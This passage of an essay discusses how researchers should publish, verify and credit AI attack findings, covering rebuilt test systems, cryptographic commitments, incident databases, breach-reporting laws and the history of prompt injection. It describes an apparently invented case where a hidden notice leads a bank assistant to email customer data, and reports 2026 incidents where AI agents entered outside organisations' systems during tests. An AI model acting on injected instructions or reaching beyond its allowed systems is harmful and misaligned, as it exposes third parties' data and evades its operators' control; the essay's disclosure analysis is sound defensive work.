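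The requests themselves may also be poor tests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from one study and found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Studies often define success ambiguously, and readers usually can't correct the figures unless the researchers logged each attempt in detail. A publisher who withholds attack strings can still release such a log, with the outcome of every run, the settings and the judge's decision.

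Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to attacks used only as proof that something can go wrong. Tarn Valley's leaked email matters even if nobody knows how often the attack works.

### Rebuilding the test system

The finder could publish a working imitation of Tarn Valley's assistant alongside the attack. The imitation would include fictional customers, a search tool that prints a fake key, and an email tool that records messages instead of sending them. Everyone could then run the attack under the same conditions without contacting the bank, and a program could check the result.

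Maiorano built four such targets, small programs that imitate AI services with different defences. One has no defences, one has only the phrase filter, one has only limits on usage, and the last combines these defences with further controls. Comparing the results shows a researcher which defence stops an attack. Maiorano ran the main experiment ten times on each target and got identical counts every time.

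The four targets use fixed rules instead of a language model, so they will behave the same way in five years, but they can't show how often a real model would follow the attack's instructions. Maiorano says real applications will behave differently. A fifth target puts a real Gemini model behind the same defences. This is more realistic, but it only works as long as Google offers that model.

Even a simple test system can give misleading results if it sends attacks too quickly. Two of Maiorano's targets rejected most requests because the test program sent more than five per second, so the targets appeared to block at least 98% of attacks. With a short pause between requests, one target blocked nothing and the other blocked 10% of the original prompts. Anyone publishing a test system should state how quickly to send the attacks as well as what they contain.

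### Finding a minimal prompt that restores the attack

A rebuilt system still needs a system prompt. The finder can start with the two-sentence description from the cleaned record and add general instructions until the attack works about as often as it did originally. This is much less work than imitating the whole service, and it can show which instruction made the bank vulnerable.

However, a finder who tries many prompts can easily choose one that was merely lucky. Suppose the finder tries ten substitutes, and the attack's true success rate with each is 40%. There is about a 44% chance that at least one will reach 12 successes in 20 runs and seem to match the original. The finder should test the chosen prompt again with new runs and report only those results.

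A minimal prompt is useful for rerunning the attack, but no bank ever used that prompt in its assistant, so the rerun can't confirm what happened at Tarn Valley. Another bank will learn more by testing the attack with its own prompt.

### Asking reviewers to check the original

A reviewer who promises confidentiality can compare the raw record with the cleaned one, inspect the logs and ask the bank whether the event happened. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) says organisers may allow authors to share sensitive material in a controlled setting for review only. Of the substitutes for reproducing an attack, confidential review is the best for confirming that the event happened, because the reviewer can see the details that identify the operator.

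Readers may overestimate how much reviewers check. At conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery, volunteers can award badges to papers whose code is documented, complete and able to run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that code can pass this check without having produced the paper's numbers. An author could submit working code but report figures from a different, luckier run. The check is also optional, and most venues do it after accepting the paper.

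Research often fails to reproduce for ordinary reasons, so sanitisation isn't necessarily the cause when a cleaned attack fails. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years examining 744 papers on AI and security. Only 298 came with code or other research materials. The team could run 46% of those, and only 20% of the code collections they tested gave the published results. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) covers research that uses AI to check software flaws. Materials were publicly available for 59 of 104 papers, and only 10 of the 18 sets that Chen tested completed their stated workflow without repairs.

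An attack can run successfully without supporting the claim made about it. Chen checked some attacks against patched software, where a real exploit should fail. Tarn Valley's reviewer could similarly send the same mortgage question without the hidden notice. If the assistant still emailed customer data to a stranger, the notice wasn't the cause.

### Committing to a file that stays private

A reviewer may see the file months after publication and needs to know that the finder hasn't changed it since. A cryptographic commitment lets the reviewer check this using the file's fingerprint, a short code called a hash. Analysts use the same kind of code to recognise exact copies of malware. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

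1. The finder saves the final record as one file and stops editing it.
2. A computer generates a random value of a fixed length, such as 32 bytes, and the finder stores it privately with the file.
3. The finder puts the random value in front of the file and calculates the fingerprint of the two together.
4. The finder publishes the fingerprint somewhere dated that they can't quietly alter, such as the printed paper.
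5. Later, the finder gives the file and the random value to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published fingerprint.

Without the random value, a reader could discover short or predictable text by hashing guesses until one matches. If the file contained a publicly known template with one bank's name filled in, a reader could try 4,000 bank names in well under a second. With 32 random bytes in front, the reader would also have to guess one of about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The finder must keep the random value secret until it is time to show the file, and if they lose it, they can no longer prove that the file matches the published hash.

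A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed when the finder published the fingerprint and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the contents are true, because a finder could invent a transcript and publish its fingerprint. They could also publish fingerprints of ten different accounts and later show only the most convenient one. Publishing all the fingerprints in a single numbered list makes such selective disclosure easier to notice.

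Committing to the raw record can conflict with privacy. If Tarn Valley asks the finder to delete Ines Calder's details, the finder has to destroy the only file that matches the fingerprint. It is safer to replace the customer's details and the key before making the commitment, while keeping the attack and the system prompt intact. Each record should also have a separate fingerprint and random value, so that the finder can show the bank its own record without revealing anyone else's.

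### What three papers released

Researchers have combined these methods in different ways.

| Paper | Public material | Withheld material | Who can request it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ADVERSA* | Code, conversation logs, scores and judges' reasons | Attack prompts and two of the five objectives | Researchers who write to the author; only summaries of the two objectives, for verified safety researchers |
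| Schwarz | Test procedure, cleaned prompts, scoring rules and notes on redactions | Full transcripts and details of high-risk triggers | Peer reviewers and affected developers |
| Maiorano | Four test systems, attack prompts, paraphrases and stored results | The program that ran the main experiment | Reviewers, who can ask for a ready-built copy |

*ADVERSA* would be hard to check even with the prompts. Its author held one conversation for each combination of objective and model, 15 in total, and acknowledges that the results have no estimate of variation. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate from about 21% to 100% by the Wilson method, so a researcher who repeated a successful conversation and got a refusal would not have contradicted the original result.

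Schwarz generally ran each test 50 or 100 times per model and published the counts with intervals, so a developer who receives the full transcripts has results to compare against. In the public version, he replaced details such as file locations and credentials in the models' responses with placeholders but kept the sequence of steps. He offers reviewers and affected developers a cryptographic commitment to the restricted files, which serves as a fingerprint of them. If he had published this fingerprint, with a secret random value included in the calculation, everyone else could have recorded it too. Independent researchers and operators who use the affected models have no automatic access to the files.

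Maiorano withholds the testing program for commercial reasons, not for safety. Maiorano writes that nobody needs the program to reproduce the reported numbers, but acknowledges in the appendix that fully rerunning the main experiment requires it. Outsiders can recalculate the tables from the stored results and repeat the paraphrase test with a short program of their own, but they can't fully rerun the main experiment. Maiorano also published a fingerprint of each attack prompt, which the software checks before sending the prompt. The fingerprints need no random value because the prompts are already public.

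### How often authors share data on request

*ADVERSA*'s offer to supply prompts on request is useful only if the author replies and agrees. Medical researchers have tested similar promises by writing to the people who made them.

| Test | Requests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals* | 10 | 4 refusals, 3 without a reply, 2 dead email addresses, 1 request for more details |
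| *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* | 38 | 16 replies; 6 authors sent data |
| *Data sharing statements* | 419 | 137 replies; 43 authors able or willing to share |
| Gabelica and colleagues, as reported in *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* | 1,792 | 123 authors sent usable data |

In the largest test, only 6.9% of the authors kept their promise to share data. *Data sharing statements* reports that another 49 authors said they would share if the person asking met certain conditions. Most of those 49 cited legal or ethical restrictions, or said the data were proprietary.

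These figures may not apply to attack prompts. Medical data can contain patients' private information, while a prompt may be one paragraph that takes a minute to send. But an author who withheld a prompt because it was dangerous has to decide whether to trust the person asking for it, and may find it easier not to answer. A finder who expects to change jobs or lose interest could leave the full record and written rules for access with a university or a coordination centre, so that researchers can still request the record after the finder's email address stops working.

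## Whether affected organisations should be named

The finder who cleaned Tarn Valley's record assumed that the bank's name should stay out of it. The bank would presumably agree, but its customers might not. If an assistant can email account details to a stranger, the people whose accounts it can search have good reason to want to know which bank runs it. Two American non-profits that collect reports of AI failures have taken opposite positions on naming organisations.

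### Anonymous reports and public ones

MITRE, which runs ATLAS and the CVE catalogue of software flaws, also launched an AI Incident Sharing scheme that lets anyone submit a report through a public website (MITRE, 2024). MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community, whose members receive anonymised data about incidents in working AI systems.

Supporters of anonymity argue that companies will share more if it doesn't embarrass them. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, MITRE's Christina Liaghati says that organisations needn't worry about reputational damage, because MITRE sanitises and anonymises their reports, and that the form has few required fields. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, compare the scheme with CVE and with ASIAS, a system for sharing aviation safety data. ASIAS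 seems the closer match, since CVE entries are public and name the product. These accounts don't include the number of reports MITRE has received, so we can't tell from them whether anonymity brings in reports that companies would otherwise have withheld.

MITRE names products in its public case studies. Colter and colleagues summarise one about Ray, software that attackers exploited for seven months, hijacking computing time worth almost $1 billion. The summary names Ray but none of the companies whose machines the attackers used. Anyone running Ray could check their own systems after reading it, and a list of victims wouldn't have helped them do so.

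Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database and read them. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that editors build each record from public sources, such as news articles and court filings, and don't rule on whether every claim is true. Each record has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (usually the operator, but sometimes a person misusing the system), the harmed party and the system itself. Editors aren't allowed to guess the developer from a product's style or popularity. If the sources don't identify the developer, editors enter a general description, such as "chatbot developers".

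The rules give harmed individuals more privacy than companies. Editors first enter the kind of person harmed, and add a name only if it makes the record materially more useful. If a local newspaper names an elderly woman who lost money to a scam, the database would list only "elderly scam victims", but it might name someone who had publicly sued over the same scam.

The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) later analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. These figures don't measure how many people use the database. Atherton and McGregor warn readers not to treat a company's total as a safety rating, because companies with many products tend to collect more entries.

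Supporters of naming often say it makes companies accountable. The database's stated aim is the more modest one of helping people avoid repeating failures. *From Incidents to Insights* found that having an identifiable responsible party didn't necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly. This suggests that naming a company often achieves little by itself, though the study can't show how the same companies would have behaved if nobody had named them.

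*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that incident reporting can serve both learning and accountability. It also finds little guidance on how to design such a system for AI. The two collections differ in when they can accept a case. Harbour Lane could tell MITRE about a refund attack the day after it happened, but the AI Incident Database would need a public source. The database also normally treats a demonstration that harmed nobody as an "issue" instead of an incident. If a newspaper later reported stolen refunds, the shop could be named in the AI Incident Database but anonymous in MITRE's collection, and a member of MITRE's community might match the two.

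### What a name tells people

The case for naming is usually strongest for the developer. Thousands of operators may rely on one model, and they can't tell whether a warning applies to them unless they know which model failed. Naming the developer also reveals little about where the attack took place. The main risk is unfairness, because an attack that works on one model often works on its rivals. A record that names only one developer should therefore list any other models the finder tested, or note that the finder tested no others.

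Whether to name an operator depends partly on whether its customers need to do something. The Harbour Lane attack cost the shop money, but its customers had nothing to change or check, so "a furniture retailer" would be enough in the public account. If the assistant had sent out customers' passwords, the customers would need to change them, but the shop could write to them directly, which is quicker and more reliable than a security researcher's blog post. Public naming is much easier to justify if the shop can't work out which customers to contact, or refuses to contact them.

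Operators who sell their product to other businesses are a different case. When Rehberger named Devin, he gave its users a warning they could not have got any other way. Naming Tarn Valley would not help other banks in this way, since they don't use its assistant. It could also discourage the next bank from letting a finder test its systems. Tarn Valley would have a weaker claim to anonymity if it left the fault in place after the agreed deadline, because customers could then protect themselves only by moving their accounts or asking the bank to keep the assistant away from those accounts.

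Third parties usually have the best claim to privacy, because they didn't choose the AI system that harmed them. The person or company responsible should tell them privately and let them decide what to say. However, a third party may hold other people's data, and those people may need a warning too. The third party should normally warn them, since it knows what it stored and whom to contact.

### Who learned what in 2026

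In three cases from 2026, AI models got into the systems of organisations unconnected to the models' work. In each case, the developer was also the operator, because it was running its own models in training or tests.

| Case | Who made the affected organisation's name public | When the developer told it | What stayed private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Anthropic named none of them | Notices on 27 July; Anthropic had still not reached one by 30 July | The names and, at first, all the transcripts |
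| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face itself, on 16 July | By 21 July | The name of the main model involved |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister, on 24 September | Email of 10 September | OpenAI's email and the government's messages, until ministers released them |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July. Staff identified the three incidents on 24 July, sent notices on 27 July and published on 30 July. The post names Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, and the public models involved. Fortune (2026) confirmed that Anthropic did not name the affected organisations. Neither of the two that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

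Anthropic published before it had reached the third organisation, and withholding the names made this much less risky. Naming that organisation could have drawn other attackers to a company that still didn't know it had a problem. However, Claude had obtained passwords or keys and several hundred rows of live data from one of the organisations. It is unclear from the post whether those rows described people. If they did, those people couldn't know that the announcement concerned them and had to rely on the organisation to tell them.

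The anonymity was also incomplete. The post describes one victim as a security company that routinely scans new Python packages for malware. Few companies do that, so a reader could reduce the candidates to a short list. Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of that incident within a week. It held back the rest to protect the organisations, but said it was discussing an outside review in which METR, an independent evaluator, would see everything. Incident trackers can't name the organisations unless another source identifies them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in a public monitor, names Anthropic but refers to the victims only as three organisations.

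Hugging Face named itself as a victim when it announced a breach on 16 July, but the public did not yet know whose system was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July and announced its role on the 21st. By then, naming Hugging Face did no further harm. The same account names Modal, a cloud company, but not the Modal customer whose application the agents had also entered. Modal's other customers could ask the company whether the problem affected them, and did not need to know which customer it was.

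The Medicare case went worst. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs.

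Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. News of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then named OpenAI and the portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's delay and wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

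According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. Waiting for a complete account is reasonable before publishing, but it doesn't justify delaying a private warning, because Services Australia couldn't repair a fault it didn't know about. The two weeks between the email and Albanese's announcement were easier to defend, since the agency used part of that time to confirm the flaw and start repairing it.

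If no patient records left the portal, patients didn't need to act, and the argument for naming the portal rested on accountability. That argument is stronger for a government agency than for a furniture shop, because the public pays for the agency and can't switch to another one. Information Age reports that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. If OpenAI and the agency had spoken by phone at the start, they could have reduced that worry by agreeing a date.

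### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

Researchers, rather than the developer or the affected site, revealed a fourth case in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a long-dormant wiki for German software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company had treated the posts as misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits), whereas it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident. The label evidently affected how quickly outsiders heard about the case.

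OpenAI published its promised rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of earlier cases. Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable.

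Cases with an outside victim are therefore the most likely to have no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face case would have gone on this slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case probably would have too. If the twelve-day target had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have aimed to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed the agency.

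A fixed date for publication could be dangerous if the victim hasn't finished its repairs. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that OpenAI may publish some cases before it has finished investigating or fixing them, but that security, legal and responsible-disclosure requirements come first in serious cases involving third parties. That is sensible for publication, but the published tracks lack a separate, much shorter deadline for telling the victim. OpenAI could promise to contact an affected organisation within, say, two days of identifying it, and still take months over the public report.

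OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and the company decides which cases qualify. In The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI says that no industry-wide standard exists and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. The newspaper dates one of the first six cases, in which a model uploaded a file in order to cite it, to October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it. OpenAI also cautions that the six reports don't show how often such behaviour happens.

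### Where the law decides

Some laws make disclosure compulsory, though most of them require a report to an authority instead of a public announcement. The table gives the main duties in the European Union and two American states.

| Law | Who must report | To whom, and how fast | Who else finds out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that controls the personal data | Data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible | The people affected, if the risk to them is high |
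| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency: a warning within 24 hours, details within 72 | Affected users |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The developer | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No automatic publication |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | The company that provides the system | National authority, within 15 days at most and sooner for the gravest cases | No automatic publication |
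| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | State emergency office, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The public, through an anonymised yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The state, within 72 hours | No automatic publication of each report |

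The GDPR comes closest to requiring publication. An organisation must tell people directly when a breach is likely to put them at high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, it must instead make a public announcement or do something equally effective. It doesn't have to notify the data protection authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If Tarn Valley were in the EU, it could argue that this exception covered Ines Calder's details, because they went only to an authorised tester who deleted them. It would still have to keep an internal record of the breach.

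Under a law like the GDPR, whoever controls the data must report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. This works badly when only the intruder knows. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, and Services Australia didn't know for almost three months. For each of them, the 72 hours would have started only after the AI developer got in touch.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. It would normally cover a coding agent that people install on their computers. It probably wouldn't cover Harbour Lane's assistant, because the shop runs it on its own website and doesn't sell it as a product. A finder's good-faith test doesn't count as active exploitation, so makers would not have to report every entry in an attack collection. When the duty applies,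 the maker must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Those users learn the product's name, but the Act doesn't require the maker to name the customers who were attacked.

The incident-reporting rules in the AI laws cover a narrow set of events. The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition covers certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare access caused no known injury, and an agent reading files on a statistics portal would probably fall outside California's definition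 unless investigators found that sort of deception.

A confidential report to an authority can serve some of the purposes of public naming. The authority learns who was responsible, can ask for evidence and can compare the case with others, while competitors and attackers learn nothing. California also exempts these reports from public-records requests. The arrangement depends on the authority acting on the reports, which outsiders can't easily check from an anonymised yearly summary.

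Finders rarely have these duties, but their reports can start an operator's deadline. If a finder emails Tarn Valley on a Friday evening with proof that its assistant has leaked customers' data, the bank's 72 hours may run out on Monday evening. The finder should therefore phone the security team as well.

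## Crediting and protecting the people who find flaws

Many finders receive no money for a report, so public credit is often their only reward. A good reputation can bring them work and make the next company more likely to read their emails. Credit also records who found a flaw first and helps readers judge a source, since a finder whose last ten reports proved correct deserves more trust than an unknown account. But naming a finder can reveal whose system they were testing.

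### Roles in a CVE record

The CVE Program's format for recording software flaws has an optional section for credits. Each credit can name a person, an organisation or a tool and give one of nine roles. Tarn Valley's assistant runs on the bank's own systems and probably wouldn't get a CVE entry, but if several people contributed to the attack on the bank, an attack collection could use the same roles to credit them.

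| Role | What it covers | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finder | Identifying the flaw | Priya, who sent the fake IT notice and saw the assistant leak data |
| Reporter | Notifying the vendor | Tom, the colleague who wrote to the bank |
| Analyst | Checking that the flaw is real and how severe it is | A reviewer who reran the attack |
| Coordinator | Organising the response | A coordination centre that also contacted the model's developer |
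| Remediation developer, reviewer and verifier (three roles) | Preparing the fix, reviewing it and testing it | Three of the bank's engineers |
| Tool | Software used in the discovery | A language model that suggested wordings for the notice |
| Sponsor | Supporting the work | The security firm that employs Priya and Tom |

None of these roles fits Marek, who posted the fake-notice trick on a forum a year earlier. He had never heard of Tarn Valley, so he didn't find its flaw, but Priya might not have found it without him. The credit itself is free text, so it could say Priya adapted Marek's idea, but an attack collection would do better to add a separate role for the author of a technique, because people often rework each other's attack strings.

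CVE records are less helpful for settling who was first. They show when someone reserved the CVE number, but according to the format's documentation, that isn't necessarily when anyone discovered the flaw or told the vendor. The publisher can add those dates in an optional timeline.

### Who discovered prompt injection

People who report a flaw privately can lose credit for discovering it, as the security company Preamble did with prompt injection. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), chief executive Jeremy McHugh says the company kept its methods private because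 the attack was so simple and effective. Preamble also applied for patents on defences against the attack, which it called "Command Injection".

In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which text that GPT-3 was supposed to translate made it print something else instead. A day later, Willison quoted Goodside's examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and named the attack "prompt injection". The Decoder reported that Goodside "first became aware of the problem". Preamble published its own account on 22 September, about ten days after Goodside's post.

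However, the company's researchers had already written a paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), which reported "a major security vulnerability" in GPT-3. They submitted it on 5 September, about a week before Goodside's post, but its abstract doesn't describe the technique. Willison listed it as further reading. Goodside may not have been the first to write publicly about the flaw, but his examples were short enough for anyone to understand and try.

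Preamble's evidence for the May date is its own copy of the emails. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) accepts that Preamble's Jon Cefalu reported the flaw first and that Goodside made it public. But Selvi cites Preamble's account for this, and that account recommends Selvi's article, so the article isn't independent confirmation. Preamble also has a commercial interest in the date, since it advertises having worked on the problem longer than anyone else. OpenAI could confirm when the report arrived. If Preamble had published a cryptographic commitment to its report in May, it could have proved the date later without revealing the attack.

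Even with a proven date, someone else could have noticed the flaw earlier. A fair record would credit Preamble with the earliest known report, Goodside with the public demonstration and Willison with the name. Goodside deserves credit for more than timing, because operators could do nothing about the flaw until someone told them about it.

### Rules for recognising finders

In its disclosure policy of April 2023, OpenAI promised to recognise the first person to report a unique flaw, if the report led to a change in code or configuration. Recognising only the first report discourages people from resubmitting known flaws, but only the company sees all the reports, so a finder can't check whether somebody else was first. Requiring a change suits prompt injection badly, because an accurate report may not lead to one. Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and might not have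 qualified if the policy had applied then.

Later finders get nothing under this rule, even if they worked independently. Their reports are still useful, because if three people find the same flaw in a month, attackers can probably find it too. A public record could credit the first finder and list the others by date.

OpenAI now offers to credit reporters by name or alias in any advisory it publishes, if they ask. But its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, and it generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers. For many flaws in hosted AI products, then, the people who find them can't expect a CVE entry to show a future employer.

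0DIN's public dataset has an attribution field even in records that omit the attack prompt. This works better for jailbreaks because the credit doesn't depend on a CVE number. The summaries in 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* describe a technique and rate its severity without mentioning any operator. One describes a request disguised as the page choices in an interactive story. Naming the finder beside that summary reveals little about the finder's clients.

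### Crediting AI systems

AI systems now find flaws too, and some developers credit the systems that do. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other people's software. By default, OpenAI credits "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark" (Aardvark is its bug-finding agent), but it may also name specific people, systems or agents. A security engineer has to review each automated finding before release. The CVE format calls this role "analyst", but OpenAI's default credit doesn't mention the engineer.

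The review can be a large part of the work. According to *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), Anthropic's Mythos model reported five supposedly confirmed flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, but the maintainer's security team accepted only one as a valid CVE. Garrity also quotes Naveen Sunkavally, who found a serious flaw in the Apache program ActiveMQ with a couple of basic prompts to Claude and called the discovery "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human".

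The CVE roles can handle this without dividing the credit into percentages. Sunkavally would be the finder, because he chose the target, decided to report the flaw and can answer questions about it. Claude would be the tool, and naming it shows readers how the flaw was discovered and lets researchers track how many flaws people find with AI. Garrity's list of such flaws for Anthropic depends on people disclosing the tool.

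Reputation rankings can be unfair to people when they include automated tools. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that a tool from the company XBOW became the first non-human to top the platform's US leaderboard, after reporting 285 flaws. Companies use such rankings to judge people, and an individual can't match a system that tests many targets at once, so ranking people and tools separately would help. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt attributes the tool's success to checking findings with predictable software instead of trusting a language model, so the engineers who wrote those checks deserve much of the credit.

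### When a finder's name reveals the operator

The cleaned Tarn Valley record might describe any of five banks. If the record credits Priya, a reader can look up her employer, whose website may list its clients. If two of the five banks are on that list, the reader has narrowed the choice to two, and if only one is, the reader has identified the bank. Crediting a freelance finder carries the same risk if an online CV or conference biography mentions past clients.

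Delaying credit helps only if something changes in the meantime. For example, the bank might agree to let Priya name it once it has repaired the search tool. Otherwise, a reader can still identify the bank a year later by finding the old client list in a web archive. Anyone who promises delayed credit should therefore set a date or condition and say who will update the record.

A pseudonym lets Priya build a public reputation without using her real name. OpenAI and many bounty platforms accept pseudonyms. But if she uses the same one for every client, anyone who connects it to her can reexamine all those records knowing they are hers. Using a new pseudonym each time avoids this but gives her no track record.

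She could instead take credit for the technique and leave her name off the incident. She would publish a demonstration under her own name, using an invented bank to show how a fake notice can turn a customer search into a data leak. The Tarn Valley record would appear separately, without a finder's name. This resembles Miessler's practice of discussing techniques while keeping clients' prompts private. If the two accounts share unusual wording or appear in the same week, readers will connect them.

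A sealed proof of authorship would let Priya claim credit for the incident later. She writes a statement that she found the flaw described in the anonymous record, then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the statement alongside that record. If a prospective employer doubts her, she can privately show them the statement and the secret random value used to make the commitment, provided her contract with the bank allows it. The proof can't show that the statement is true, but a signed confirmation from the bank, sealed with the statement, would make it much stronger.

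For most paid tests, the best combination seems to be public credit for the technique and a sealed proof for the incident. Priya gets something to show now, and the bank doesn't have to hope that no reader looks up her clients.

### Contest entrants and forum authors

Competition organisers can settle these questions before anyone enters. They should state in the rules whether they will publish attack strings, when, under which licence, and whether sponsors will see them first. Each entrant should choose to be credited under a real name, under a pseudonym or not at all. Adding a question to the entry form is much easier than contacting nearly 2,000 people after the contest, as Gray Swan's organisers would have had to do in 2025.

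Prize rankings are a poor guide to authorship, because contestants adapt attacks that have already worked. If one entrant invents a trick and another changes a few words to beat three more models, both have contributed. Organisers know when each attack was submitted, so they can credit the earliest known version and list important adaptations. When teams enter, they should decide how to list their members.

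CC-BY-4.0, the open licence 0DIN uses, lets authors take credit under a pseudonym. Authors who later regret being named can ask users to remove their name where that is reasonably practical. Before choosing how to be credited, entrants should know that such a request won't reach every existing copy.

People who posted prompts on a forum made the text public, but they may not have wanted it in a permanent database with their username attached. Someone might trace the username to a real name, and a developer could use it to find the person's account and close it. But a collector who removes every username uses people's work without crediting them.

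The collector should ask the author about publication and credit. If the author doesn't reply, the record could say "posted by a forum user in 2024" and give an address where the author can claim credit or ask for removal. It should describe that date as the earliest known posting, since the user may have copied the prompt from elsewhere. The author may also own the copyright in a long role-play prompt, although a single short instruction probably wouldn't qualify. A collector who puts an open licence on someone else's prompt may be granting rights they don't have.

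### Terms of service, computer misuse and copyright

For someone who finds a flaw, the most immediate risk is often losing their account. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, point out that terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that reading these terms broadly can deter researchers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. A researcher who loses access to a model can't finish studying it, even if the company never sues.

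In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop charging people under this law for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, says the department's language helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse loan advice to women may not be looking for a security flaw. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

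US copyright law adds another risk because it restricts bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. An exemption covers good-faith security research, but in October 2024 the authorities declined to add one for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. It is unclear whether typing a jailbreak into a chat box counts as bypassing such a control.

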